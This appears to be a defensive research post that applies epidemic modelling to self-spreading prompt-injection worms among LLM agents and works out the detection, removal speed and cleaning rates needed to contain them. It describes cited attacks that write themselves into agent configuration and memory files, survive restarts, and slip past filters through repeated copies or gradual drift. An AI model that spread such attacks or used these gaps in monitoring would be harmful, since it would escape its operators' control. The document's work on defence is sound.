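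Uneven transmission makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a dispersion parameter. A value below 1 means that most infected individuals infect few or no others while a handful infect many. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants running Kimi-K2.6 had a value of 0.37, within the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 estimated for SARS and COVID-19.

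With the 50% filter and *R* at 1.5, 37% of introductions die out when every agent has ten contacts, compared with 81% under Kimi's dispersion. Unevenness doesn't change the average number of new infections at the fifth hop, which is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, in both cases. Since fewer outbreaks survive under Kimi's dispersion, the survivors must be larger to give the same average. They produce about 39 new infections at the fifth hop, compared with 12 when contacts are even.

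The threshold is the same for both offices, but the uneven one is harder to judge from experience because it may go months without any spread and then have a large outbreak. Unevenness has a similar effect below the threshold. With the 80% filter, the average outbreak is still 2.5 agents, but more outbreaks fail to spread and a few are larger.

The average number of contacts gives the correct *R* only if the agents that write to the most colleagues are no more likely than others to catch the attack. Agents at the centre of an office usually send and receive more messages, which raises *R*.

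A mixture of models can have a similar effect. Suppose half the agents run on a model that never takes up the attack and the other half on one with a take rate of 0.6, so the average take rate is 0.3. If agents write to colleagues at random, an infected agent reaches five susceptible ones and infects three of them, so *R*₀ is 3 as before. If each team uses only one model and writes only within the team, an infected agent reaches ten susceptible colleagues and infects six. The filter must then catch 83% instead of 67%, even though the office has the same agents.

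*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) handles such mixtures with a matrix. Each entry is the average number of agents of one type that an infected agent of another type infects. The matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces *R*₀. It is the factor by which infections grow at each hop once the mix of types has settled. The paper uses the matrix to study unsafe behaviour that starts by accident in one agent and spreads to others, but the mathematics is the same for a deliberate attack.

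### Thresholds for the measured attacks

The early reproduction numbers in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, low enough that even a crude filter might stop the outbreaks. The formula gives thresholds of 23% for the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, about 38% for those on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 52% for the one on Kimi-K2.6.

Passing the threshold isn't enough reason to buy a filter, because one that barely passes leaves *R* just below 1, where outbreaks are still large. For example, if *R*₀ is 2.1 and the filter catches 55%, *R* is about 0.95 and the average seed leads to 18 infected agents.

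The measured values may also be too low for a larger organisation. Each simulation had only 30 assistants, and clean ones began to run out while the early infections were still spreading. The three GPT-OSS-120B runs had 90 assistants in total, and 30 were infected by the 15th time step, the cutoff for counting an infection as early. Those 30 could not have infected more than 90 assistants, so their average could not have exceeded 3 however contagious the attack was.

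More importantly, *R*₀ changes with the workplace. If people exchanged twice as many files, it might roughly double. Raising *R*₀ from 2.1 to 4.2 would raise the threshold from 52% to 76%, even with the same model, attack and filter. White and colleagues describe how this kind of change nearly wiped out the Brain virus, which spread among PCs that people started from floppy disks. Once most PCs were started from hard disks, Brain had few opportunities to spread, and after 1990 it appeared only once in IBM's sample. That decline didn't require better detectors. A firm can just as easily raise *R*₀ by connecting its agents more closely.

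An error in the take rate has the same effect. In the running example, the 80% filter is well above the minimum needed when *a* is 0.3. If the true value is 0.5, *R*₀ is 5 and the filter leaves *R* at exactly 1. In the model, such an outbreak still dies out eventually, but its average size is infinite.

Wu and colleagues warn against estimating *R*₀ from tests of a single step. In their own benchmark, they gave agents 20 tasks that another model had already begun to carry out in a harmful way, with the harmful action about to happen. Depending on the model, agents took that action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. These rates alone don't determine whether the behaviour would spread, because *R*₀ also depends on how many others each agent hands its work to. If every agent that took the harmful action also passed the behaviour on, which the benchmark didn't test,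 a 40% rate would give an *R*₀ of 0.8 with two recipients per agent and 4 with ten.

The formula also assumes that each colleague reads the attack only once, but an infected agent that keeps running will usually write to the same colleagues again. And it assumes that every message passes through the filter, which isn't true if agents can also exchange unchecked files.

The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that the filter's misses are independent. Some dependence doesn't change the threshold. Suppose an agent sends ten identical copies, and the filter either catches all ten or misses all ten. Four agents in five then infect nobody and the fifth infects three others, so *R* is still 0.6, though transmission is more uneven. But if the filter always misses one particular attack and agents copy that attack exactly, *d* is zero for it and *R* is 3, whatever share of other attacks the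 filter catches.

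## What do repeated chances to detect change?

An infected agent that the firm leaves running will write to the same colleagues again tomorrow, with the rule still attached. The monitor also gets more than one chance to catch the attack. A message may be checked when it leaves the sender, when it reaches the recipient's inbox and when the recipient saves something from it to memory. What the firm does after an alarm mostly determines whether this repetition helps the firm or the attack.

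The calculations below again assume that every check misses independently.

### Several checks on one message

Suppose *n* checks examine the same message and each catches the attack with probability *d*. All of them miss with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one raises an alarm is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Checks | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
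| 2 | 36% | 75% | 96% |
| 3 | 49% | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 67% | 97% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A monitor that catches one attack in five looks useless, yet fourteen independent monitors of that quality would catch 95%.

If the filter blocks a message whenever any check raises an alarm, *R* falls to *R*₀ × (1 − *d*)ⁿ. In the running example, where *R*₀ is 3, *R* drops below 1 with one check at a detection rate of 80%, two at 50%, or five at 20%, though the last option only lowers it to about 0.98.

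The formula applies only to independent checks, which are hard to get. Checks at different points in the attack's path are more likely to be independent than repeat runs of one program, because they look at different evidence. Each check also adds false alarms, which limits how many checks a firm can tolerate.

A monitor can combine weak signals over time rather than act on each one alone. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a defence that estimates at each step how likely each agent is to be infected, then averages those estimates, giving recent ones more weight. It stops suspecting an agent that has no flagged neighbours, is far from any known source and shows no rising trend. This makes a single odd reading less likely to get a healthy agent flagged, while a steady rise can still reveal an infected one.

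### Several copies to one colleague

Under filtering, the attack gets repeated chances as well. If the infected agent sends *m* copies to the same colleague, and each has a chance *a*(1 − *d*) of getting through and infecting it, the chance that the colleague catches the attack is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ᵐ.

In the running example, each copy has a 6% chance of succeeding. The table shows what happens when the infected agent writes to the same ten colleagues repeatedly.

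| Copies to each colleague | Chance that a given colleague becomes infected | *R* with the 80% filter | Detection rate needed for *R* below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.6 | 67% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.16 | 83% |
| 5 | 27% | 2.7 | 93% |
| 10 | 46% | 4.6 | 96.5% |
| 50 | 95% | 9.5 | 99.3% |

Sending each colleague a second copy is enough to undo the containment. At five messages a day to each colleague, the infected agent sends each of them 50 copies in two working weeks. By then nearly all of them have the rule, even though the filter still catches four copies in five. A better filter only delays this, because any filter that misses some copies will eventually let enough through.

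Infected agents seem to keep an attack long enough for repeated chances to detect it to matter. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack that writes itself into the configuration file of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In all 90 trials that followed an infected agent through five restarts, the attack was still in the file at the end.

The formula also assumes that exposures are independent, so an agent that ignored the attack this morning still has a 30% chance of taking it up this afternoon. But some agents may be resistant. In the extreme case, three of ten colleagues take up the attack the first time they read it and the other seven never do. *R* then can't exceed 3, however many copies arrive. Two copies per colleague still give an *R* of 3 × (1 − 0.8²), or 1.08, so under either assumption a second copy is enough to push *R* above 1 despite the 80% filter.

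*AgentWorm* reports measurements between these extremes. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models, with nine combinations of delivery method and malicious task. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. A trial succeeded if the agent wrote the attack to its configuration file, carried out the task after a restart and passed the attack on. The last column below applies the formula to the first-attempt rates.

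| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Repetition raised the success rate for every model, but by less than it would have if the attempts were independent. On Minimax and DeepSeek, later attempts succeeded in more than half of the trials that had failed at first. On the other three models, they succeeded in 15% to 23% of them. The paper attributes most failures on Minimax and DeepSeek to garbled output rather than refusals. This may explain the difference, because a second try can fix a random error more easily than it can change a refusal.

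Part of the shortfall probably comes from pooling the nine combinations. The easy ones succeed on the first attempt, so the retries are left with the hard ones, and later attempts look weaker even if each combination's success rate stays constant. The retries also took place within one interaction, whereas an agent that meets the attack again a week later, with its context wiped, may have no record of refusing it.

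Later exposures can also be more persuasive than the first. Wu and colleagues compared agents that received a harmful goal as a direct request with agents that inherited the same goal as half-finished work. The second group carried out the harmful action 5 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on the model. An agent that rejects the supplier's quotation might still follow the rule when a colleague hands over a job that already applies it.

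### When the first alarm removes the sender

Now suppose the firm responds to the first alarm by blocking the message and removing its sender. Each message goes to one recipient and through one check.

An infected agent's first message gets through with probability 1 − *d*. Its second gets through only if the monitor misses both, which has probability (1 − *d*)², and so on. The average number of messages that get through before the first alarm is therefore

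(1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + (1 − *d*)³ + … = (1 − *d*)/*d*.

Each of these infects its reader with probability *a*, which gives

*R* = *a*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

*R* is below 1 when *a*(1 − *d*) is less than *d*, or

*d* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

For a take rate of 0.3, the monitor needs to catch 23% of messages. The requirement never exceeds 50%, because a take rate can't exceed 1. The number of messages doesn't appear in the formula because the sum already covers an agent that would keep sending forever. The result slightly overstates *R* when an agent writes to the same colleagues repeatedly, since the agent can infect each colleague only once.

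This is because each message can now trigger an alarm, which stops the sender, or infect the recipient. With the 80% monitor, the probability of an alarm is 0.8 and that of an infection is 0.06. Sending messages more often makes both happen sooner but doesn't change their relative odds. If an infected agent keeps writing to one colleague until either the colleague is infected or the monitor stops the agent, the colleague is infected with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.8), or about 7%. Under filtering, an alarm blocks only that message and the agent can keep writing, so the colleague's chance of infection climbs towards 100%.

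The next table gives *R* for the running example under both responses.

| Detection rate | Filtering, one copy per colleague | Filtering, five copies per colleague | Removal at first alarm, any number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

A monitor that catches 30% and triggers removal does about as well as a filter that catches 95% but has to check five copies per colleague. The firm may get more from faster clean-up than from a better detector, provided removal happens before the agent sends anything else.

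Group messages weaken this advantage. If each checked message goes to *b* recipients, one miss exposes all of them, and

*R* = *ab*(1 − *d*)/*d*,

which is below 1 when

*d* > *ab*/(1 + *ab*).

With a take rate of 0.3, the monitor needs to catch 38% of messages with two recipients, 60% with five and 75% with ten. The 50% ceiling no longer applies. If all ten readers of each message take up the attack, the monitor needs to catch 91%. A firm can therefore use a less accurate monitor if it caps the size of group messages, or it can add checks. Three independent 50% checks on each ten-person message together catch 88%, which is enough at a take rate of 0.3.

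Like a group message, a shared file can reach many readers, but it can keep reaching new ones for as long as it is available. At the take rates in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 0.69 to 1.00, the removal formula gives a required detection rate of 41% to 50% with one reader per check. But one file in those simulations directly infected 14 assistants. A monitor that checked such a file only once, when its writer saved it, would need to catch about 93% of such files. If the monitor instead checked the file at every reading, and the firm withdrew it at the first alarm, each check would again cover only one reader, and the required rate would fall back to 50%.

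Removal also fails if it cleans the agent but leaves its infected files in circulation. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in which the first assistant to read an infected file never adopted the goal, but three others read the file later and became infected. Those three and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. A newly cleaned agent can likewise be reinfected by the next infected file it reads. An agent's own state may also survive cleaning. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) counts the channels by which an agent can survive its own reset. If any of them is left open, the alarm has not ended the agent's part in the outbreak.

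### Frequent weak tests and rare good ones

Epidemiologists faced a similar choice in 2020, between sensitive but slow laboratory tests and cheaper tests that missed more infections. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021) modelled repeated screening of a population in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*. They varied the test's sensitivity, how often people took it and how long results took. Frequency and speed largely determined how well screening worked, and high sensitivity added only a little.

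This is because the virus grows exponentially early in an infection. It takes only a short time to rise from a thousand copies per millilitre to a hundred thousand, so a test that needs a hundred times more virus becomes able to detect the infection soon after the more sensitive test does. A person who tests often will soon test again, when there is enough virus for the less sensitive test to detect.

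Another model shows the size of the effect. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* simulated a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day term. Ten students were infected at the start, ten more caught the virus off campus each week, and each infected student would go on to infect 2.5 others. A test that caught 70% of infections led to these totals:

- 162 infections with daily testing;
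- 243 with a test every two days;
- 379 with a test every three days;
- 1,840 with weekly testing.

A stronger test, which caught 90%, led to 149 infections when students took it daily and 1,118 when they took it weekly. The weaker test every three days therefore did much better than the stronger one every week. In these results, sensitivity is secondary only when testing is already frequent. The stronger test prevented 13 more infections than the weaker one under daily screening and 722 more under weekly screening. Daily screening with the weaker test left few infections to prevent, because about 114 of the 162 came from off campus.

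*Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* compares tests under a fixed daily budget. Testing 10% of the population with $50 laboratory tests costs the same as testing everyone with $5 antigen tests.

A firm that monitors agents faces a similar choice if it can afford either a large model that catches 95% of attacks but checks only a random tenth of messages, or a small model that catches 40% and checks every message. Suppose the firm removes an agent at the first alarm, each message has one recipient, and the take rate is 0.3. The large model then catches 9.5% of infected messages overall and leaves *R* at 2.9, while the small model lowers *R* to 0.45. The firm should buy the small model, at least against attacks that the small model can detect at all.

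The comparison with COVID-19 starts to fail at that last condition. A weak test that misses an infected person on Monday may well catch the same person on Wednesday, because the amount of virus has risen. That rise accounts for part of the benefit of repeated testing. A malicious message doesn't become easier to detect with time, so repeated checks help only to the extent that the misses are independent.

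The order of events also differs between people and agents. *Heterogeneity in testing for infectious diseases* notes that sensitive tests seem able to detect SARS-CoV-2 before a person becomes infectious. An infected agent, however, may send its first copy of the attack seconds after reading it. Monitoring outgoing messages provides no evidence until that copy leaves, though checking memory writes might provide some sooner.

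The frequency of checks on agents should also be measured by how many colleagues an infected agent can expose per check, which is *b* in the removal formula, rather than in days. With nightly scans, an agent that sends 200 messages between scans has 200 chances to infect others before the next one.

More frequent tests can't prevent transmission from people who don't comply with testing or isolation. *Enhanced testing can substantially improve defence against several types of respiratory virus* separates these transmissions from the others that remain under mass testing, which come from people who would isolate but have not yet tested positive. Agents that exchange files outside the monitor's view are like the people who don't comply.

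### What studies of AI agents have varied

No published experiment appears to have run a propagating attack among AI agents while varying either the detection rate or the number of checks, so the removal threshold has not been tested directly. Researchers could build such a test fairly easily from existing work. The judge in *Share-Borne AI Virus* already labels which files carry the attack, so they could simulate monitors of different quality by flagging labelled files at random, at rates from 10% to 90%. They could then run the same outbreak once with filtering and once with removal.

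Some theoretical work is closely related but does not model repeated checks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) calculates the chance of an outbreak for different numbers of readers and different success rates, using the same simple branching model as the single-exposure threshold. *Reachability, Not Observation* studies the software that approves or refuses each action an agent requests. It treats the approval rate as the average number of offspring in a branching process, so a setting an operator might choose for convenience can determine whether an outbreak grows.

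The closest thing to a test of removal is a projection in *AgentWorm*, which puts the attack's measured success rates into an epidemic model of 40,000 agents. Each cycle, every infected agent contacts five others, and operators clean a fixed share of the infected agents, which can then be reinfected. When operators clean 5% per cycle, the infected share settles at 95–97%, depending on the model the agents run on. When they clean 50%, it settles at 37–58%. *AgentWorm* also varies the number of contacts, using the average success rate of 63%. Cleaning half the infected agents per cycle ends the outbreak if each infected agent contacts one other, but not if it contacts two or more.

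The paper concludes that frequent clean-up cannot prevent a large outbreak on its own, but its equations support only the narrower claim that clean-up fails when it removes too small a share of infected agents. In the model, the number of infected agents multiplies by 1 + *kp* in each cycle, where *k* is the number of contacts and *p* the success rate, and cleaning then removes a share of the total. The outbreak shrinks if that share exceeds *kp*/(1 + *kp*), the same formula as the removal threshold for group messages. With five contacts, the threshold is 67% for agents running Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for those running Minimax-M2.5. The researchers tried only 5% and 50%. Finding and cleaning about four in five infected agents every cycle would be hard but far from impossible, and anything that reduces contacts lowers the threshold. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate, 39% is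 enough.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) varies a monitor's sensitivity over many repeated checks, though against a different kind of threat. Its simulated agents answer questions, some of which have answers that change, and learn by asking one another. Partway through, one agent turns hostile and starts giving a fixed, useless reply, which the others may store as knowledge. The monitor uses a method from factory quality control. At every step, it reduces the whole group's behaviour to one number and raises an alarm if that number is too far from its recent average.

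The researchers set the alarm threshold at two, three or five standard deviations and ran each condition 100 times, with a simple function in place of the language model to save money. At all three settings, an agent that changed gradually set off fewer alarms than one that changed quickly, even though both ended up equally hostile. The monitor had hundreds of chances to detect the gradual change, but it kept updating its baseline for normal behaviour, which came to include the hostile agent's influence. Keeping the baseline fixed did not solve the problem, because the monitor then raised alarms about ordinary learning.

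The formula for repeated checks doesn't apply to this monitor, because what it missed at one step affected what it looked for at the next. A firm that wants repeated checks to improve its chance of catching an attack would do better to compare each message or memory entry with something the attack can't change, such as a record of which instructions came from the agents' owners.

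## How quickly must an infected agent be removed?

Removing agents at the first alarm works even with a poor monitor, as long as the agent stops at once. Usually it doesn't. Somebody has to read the alarm, or a program has to act on it, and the agent keeps sending in the meantime. If *L* further messages reach one reader each before the removal takes effect, they infect *aL* more agents on average, so

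*R* = *a*(1 − *d*)/*d* + *aL*.

The first term covers the messages that the monitor missed before the alarm, and the second covers those that escaped after it. *R* is below 1 when

*L* < 1/*a* − (1 − *d*)/*d*.

The table gives *R* for a take rate of 0.3.

| Messages that escape after the alarm | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
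| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.2 |

A firm can tolerate three escaped messages with a perfect detector and two with a 50% detector. Replacing the 50% detector with the perfect one lowers *R* by *a*, whatever the take rate, and stopping the agent one message sooner would lower it by the same amount. Improving a detector from 80% to 95% lowers *R* by only a fifth as much.

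An agent that sends 50 messages over an eight-hour day takes about half an hour to send three, and one that sends 200 takes about seven minutes. A person who checks alarms twice a day will be too late to stop either one.

The number of escaped messages or files that can be tolerated falls quickly as attacks become more contagious. At the take rates measured for shared files, 0.69 to 1.00, even with a perfect detector, at most one escaped file with a single reader can be tolerated. Group messages also lower the limit, because each one that escapes infects *ab* agents on average, where *a* is the take rate and *b* is the number of recipients. With a take rate of 0.3 and four recipients, one escaped message infects 1.2 agents, which is already too many.

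A firm has longer to remove an infected agent if it leaves the filter on in the meantime. *L* counts only messages that reach a reader, so if the 80% filter keeps blocking, an infected agent can send 15 messages after the first alarm before *R* reaches 1. With a 50% filter, it can send four. A monitor that only reads logs leaves the firm less time. The flagged message has already reached its reader when the monitor raises an alarm, so *L* is at least 1 from the start.

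Removal can also come too late when an agent sends many messages at once. If the mail agent writes to all ten colleagues within a second, no response to the first alarm will catch the other nine messages, so only the filter can stop them. The office can prevent this by holding outgoing messages in a queue until the monitor has checked them, and freezing the whole queue at the first alarm. Investigation and cleaning can then take as long as they need, because *L* is measured only until the agent can no longer send.

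### The deadline for internet worms

Internet worms posed the same problem at a much larger scale. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. The simulation assumed a perfect detector that alerted every other machine a fixed time after each infection, so that they could respond.

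In one version, the other machines responded by ignoring all traffic from the infected one, which has the same effect on spread as removing it. If the lag was under 20 minutes, the worm reached less than 1% of the machines within a day. If it was two hours or more, the worm reached all of them.

The 20-minute deadline follows from the formula for *L*. An infected machine tries 12,000 addresses in that time, and about one address in 11,930 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine finds roughly one victim before the others cut it off. *R* is therefore about 1 if the detector never misses. By the same arithmetic, the deadline for a worm that tries addresses ten times as fast is about two minutes. In the simulations, that faster worm infected no more than 10% of the machines when the lag was three minutes.

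In the other version, the defenders blocked the worm's content instead of the machines sending it. Once they had the worm's signature, a pattern that identifies its code, every machine dropped any traffic that matched. This gave the defenders two hours to respond instead of 20 minutes, because one report was enough to stop every later infection, including those from machines that nobody had identified yet. For the faster worm, they had 18 minutes.

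After the first alarm, a firm can block similar messages from every agent as well as removing the sender. This works only if copies of the attack resemble one another. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that keeps changing its form could, in the extreme case, require a new signature for every infected machine. Blocking content would then be no better than blocking senders. Agents that rephrase an attack as they pass it on bring the firm closer to that extreme.

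The deadlines must also allow for chance. After four hours with no defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of the machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. Moore and colleagues therefore set their deadlines so that the defence would hold in 95% of outbreaks. A firm that allows exactly three escaped messages because the average comes out below 1 has no such margin.

Reacting quickly did not make up for gaps in the defence. Blocking by the 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm trying 100 addresses a second still reached at least 18% of the machines, even when the defenders reacted in under a second.

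Moore and colleagues concluded that the response had to be automatic. During the real Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days to fix most of the machines that had the flaw the worm exploited.

Limiting how fast agents can send messages would help. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to restrict how quickly each machine can contact new ones, which they say could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten but would leave its growth exponential. The limit helps more when combined with removal, because an infected agent sends fewer messages before the firm stops it. If each agent can send only one message every ten minutes, an infected agent that is removed after 25 minutes can send at most three.

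### When cleaned agents can be infected again

A firm that cleans the accounts agent will want it back in service. The agent returns with the same model and inbox, so it can be reinfected by the same rule. Epidemiologists describe this with the SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model.

Reinfection barely changes the threshold, because early in an outbreak almost no agents have been cleaned yet. It changes what happens above the threshold. An outbreak that runs out of clean agents would normally end, but here the firm keeps supplying new ones. The infected share instead settles at an endemic level, where new infections and cleanings balance. Each infected agent then infects exactly one other on average, which happens when the clean share of agents is 1/*R*. The infected share is therefore

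1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 2, half the agents are infected at any time. If *R* is 1.2, one in six is.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this model to agents that exchange images. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that has long been out of date, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the agents split at random into pairs, each with a questioner and an answerer. The questioner picked an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the answerer stored the image. The attack was an altered image that questioners tended to pick and that made agents produce a harmful output.

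Let *i* be the infected share, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Half of the agents ask questions in each round, so the share in the next round is

*i*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)*i*ₜ + β*i*ₜ(1 − *i*ₜ)/2.

The outbreak dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. An infected agent infects β/2 others per round while nearly all agents are clean, and it stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so *R* is β/(2γ). The condition β ≤ 2γ is therefore the usual threshold, *R* ≤ 1.

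The attack spread to almost every agent in a simulation of 256 agents. It also reached almost every agent within 32 rounds in a simulation of one million, although the researchers started that simulation with 1,024 infected agents to save computing time.

An infected agent recovered only when its album dropped the malicious image. The album held a fixed number of images and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones. Cutting it from ten images to two slowed one version of the attack, so that 54% of agents were infected after 16 rounds instead of 78%. But the infected share still reached 90%, about five rounds later than with ten images.

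The model predicts a much better result. An agent answers every second round on average, so a two-image album turns over in about four rounds, which makes γ roughly a quarter. Even if every transmission succeeded, the infected share should have settled near 50%. It didn't, probably because infected agents kept receiving fresh copies before the old one dropped out, while the model assumes that an infected agent recovers at the same rate whatever it receives. A firm that relies on old memory entries expiring would have the same problem. To clean an agent reliably, it has to cut the agent off from other infected agents first.

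Gu and colleagues proposed β ≤ 2γ as a rule for designing defences but left open how to build one that meets it. A filter lowers the transmission rate β and cleaning raises the recovery rate γ, so the rule suggests using both. Without a filter, if every transmission succeeds, half the infected agents must recover in each round. A filter that blocks 80% of transmissions reduces that to one in ten.

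### How much cleaning is enough?

In the SIS model used in *AgentWorm* (first titled *ClawWorm*), cleaning contains an outbreak when the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle exceeds *kp*/(1 + *kp*), where *k* is the number of contacts per cycle and *p* is the chance that a contact succeeds. The paper nevertheless concludes from this model that cleaning can't contain an outbreak.

The choice of *p* matters because *AgentWorm*'s success rates leave out victims that passed the attack on but failed to carry out its malicious task. When the researchers restricted which commands the agents could run, none carried out the task, yet agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. A firm that removes an agent only after a dangerous command would never remove these carriers.

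The next table gives the cleaning needed at five contacts per cycle, first using the paper's definition of success and then using the share of trials in which the victim passed the attack on.

| Model | Full success | Passed the attack on | Cleaning needed, full success | Cleaning needed, passing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 95% | 81% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
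| GLM-5 | 56% | 63% | 74% | 76% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 64% | 74% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 55% | 67% | 73% |

Counting every agent that passes on the attack raises the required cleaning rate by two to six percentage points. With the paper's own success rates, cleaning 80% of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak for four of the five models and leave about 2% of Minimax agents infected.

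A better argument for the paper's conclusion, which the paper doesn't make, assumes that the firm finds each infection one cycle late. The paper's model lets the firm clean agents in the same cycle they become infected. With the delay, the number of infected agents multiplies by 1 − γ + *kp* per cycle, where γ is the share of infected agents cleaned, *k* is the number of contacts each has per cycle, and *p* is the attack's success rate. The outbreak shrinks only if γ exceeds *kp*. With five contacts, *kp* is between 2.0 and 4.2, so even cleaning every known infection wouldn't stop the outbreak. This is the same deadline that Moore and colleagues found. At the average success rate of 63%, an infected agent infects about three others per cycle, so the firm has roughly a third of a cycle to clean it.

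*AgentWorm* doesn't say how many hours a cycle lasts, which a firm would need to know to turn these percentages into a schedule. The projection also assumes that success rates stay constant from hop to hop. In chains of up to five hops, that was nearly true for attacks that agents spread by recommending an infected add-on, which succeeded at 96% of hops. Attacks that agents had to retype succeeded at 74%, because each retyping weakened the instructions. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

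### Filtering and cleaning together

With a filter in place, only a share 1 − *d* of the contacts that would have succeeded still do. The outbreak then shrinks if

*kp*(1 − *d*) < γ/(1 − γ).

Here *d* is the chance of stopping a whole contact. In *AgentWorm*, one contact could involve three attempts of up to eight turns each, so a filter that blocks one message but lets the conversation continue may have a *d* much lower than its detection rate per message. A monitor that ends the conversation at the first alarm may have a *d* higher than its rate per message, because it has several chances to detect the attack.

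The table gives the detection rate needed at each level of cleaning, again with five contacts per cycle and the paper's definition of success.

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Kimi-K2.5 | Average of the five models | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 25% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 60% | 25% | 52% | 64% |
| 75% | none | 5% | 29% |

At the average attack success rate, a filter that stops 80% of contacts still leaves about 90% of agents infected if the cleaning rate is 5%, because infected agents stay active long enough to get past almost any filter. At the same success rate, 50% cleaning without a filter leaves about half of agents infected. Combining 50% cleaning with the 80% filter reduces the number of infected agents by about 18% per cycle until the outbreak ends.

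Combining cleaning with a filter also works better than cleaning alone when cleaning is late. If the firm finds infections a cycle after they happen, the condition becomes *kp*(1 − *d*) < γ, and no amount of cleaning would work alone. With 50% cleaning, the filter must stop 84% of contacts at the average success rate, or 88% for Minimax, so an 80% filter is no longer enough.

Lowering the take rate helps in the same way. *AgentWorm* used four of the models to test security rules that agents' owners had published. The strictest barred agents from changing their own files on instructions from a message, web page or add-on, and cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. With 50% cleaning, that lowers the detection rate a filter needs from 69% to 46%. The researchers reasonably judge the rules unreliable as a sole defence, but the rules can still make a mediocre filter good enough.

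### What cleaning has to reach

All these calculations assume that cleaning an agent removes the attack completely. Restarting the agent alone does not increase the removal rate γ, because the agent reloads the attack from its memory file.

Finding every copy of an attack is difficult because an agent can store it in many places. Zha and Wang searched the source code of three agent frameworks for files and other stores that an agent can write to and that later load into its context. They found 31, between 8 and 12 in each framework. Many held task notes that the agent consults on a schedule, whether or not anyone has sent it a message. In their tests, one infected file of this kind was enough to make the agent send the attack onward at its next scheduled turn. A clean-up that misses such a file may therefore fail within minutes.

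Incomplete cleaning lowers the effective γ. If a firm treats 80% of its infected agents per cycle but leaves a working copy of the worm in one of every four it treats, it cleans only 60%. At *AgentWorm*'s average success rate, cleaning 80% would have ended the outbreak without a filter, but at 60% the firm also needs a filter that stops 52% of contacts.

Zha and Wang's defence is useful here because it doesn't require the firm to find every copy. It stops an agent from re-reading a suspect file while the agent can still take risky actions, so a copy that the clean-up missed can stay in the file without restarting the outbreak.

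This works only if the label that marks a file as suspect survives restarts and renaming. The labels also give the firm a list of what to clean, so nobody has to guess which of Monday's notes came from the quotation.

Zha and Wang distinguish reads that give the model a file's text from reads by an ordinary program that returns only a limited result, such as whether the file has a valid format. This matters for clean-up because an infected agent that searches its own memory for the attack has to read the attack again while it can still use its tools. An ordinary program can instead restore the file from a trusted copy without exposing any agent to the attack.

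The defence provably stops any attack from getting into a file, returning to an agent's context and then causing a risky action, however well the attack evades detectors. The proof assumes that the system controls every risky action and every read that reaches a model, and that it starts from files known to be clean. An agent that can open files outside the system's control breaks the first assumption. The defence also labels everything an agent writes after reading outside text. In an office that runs on email, that could be most of the mail agent's notes.

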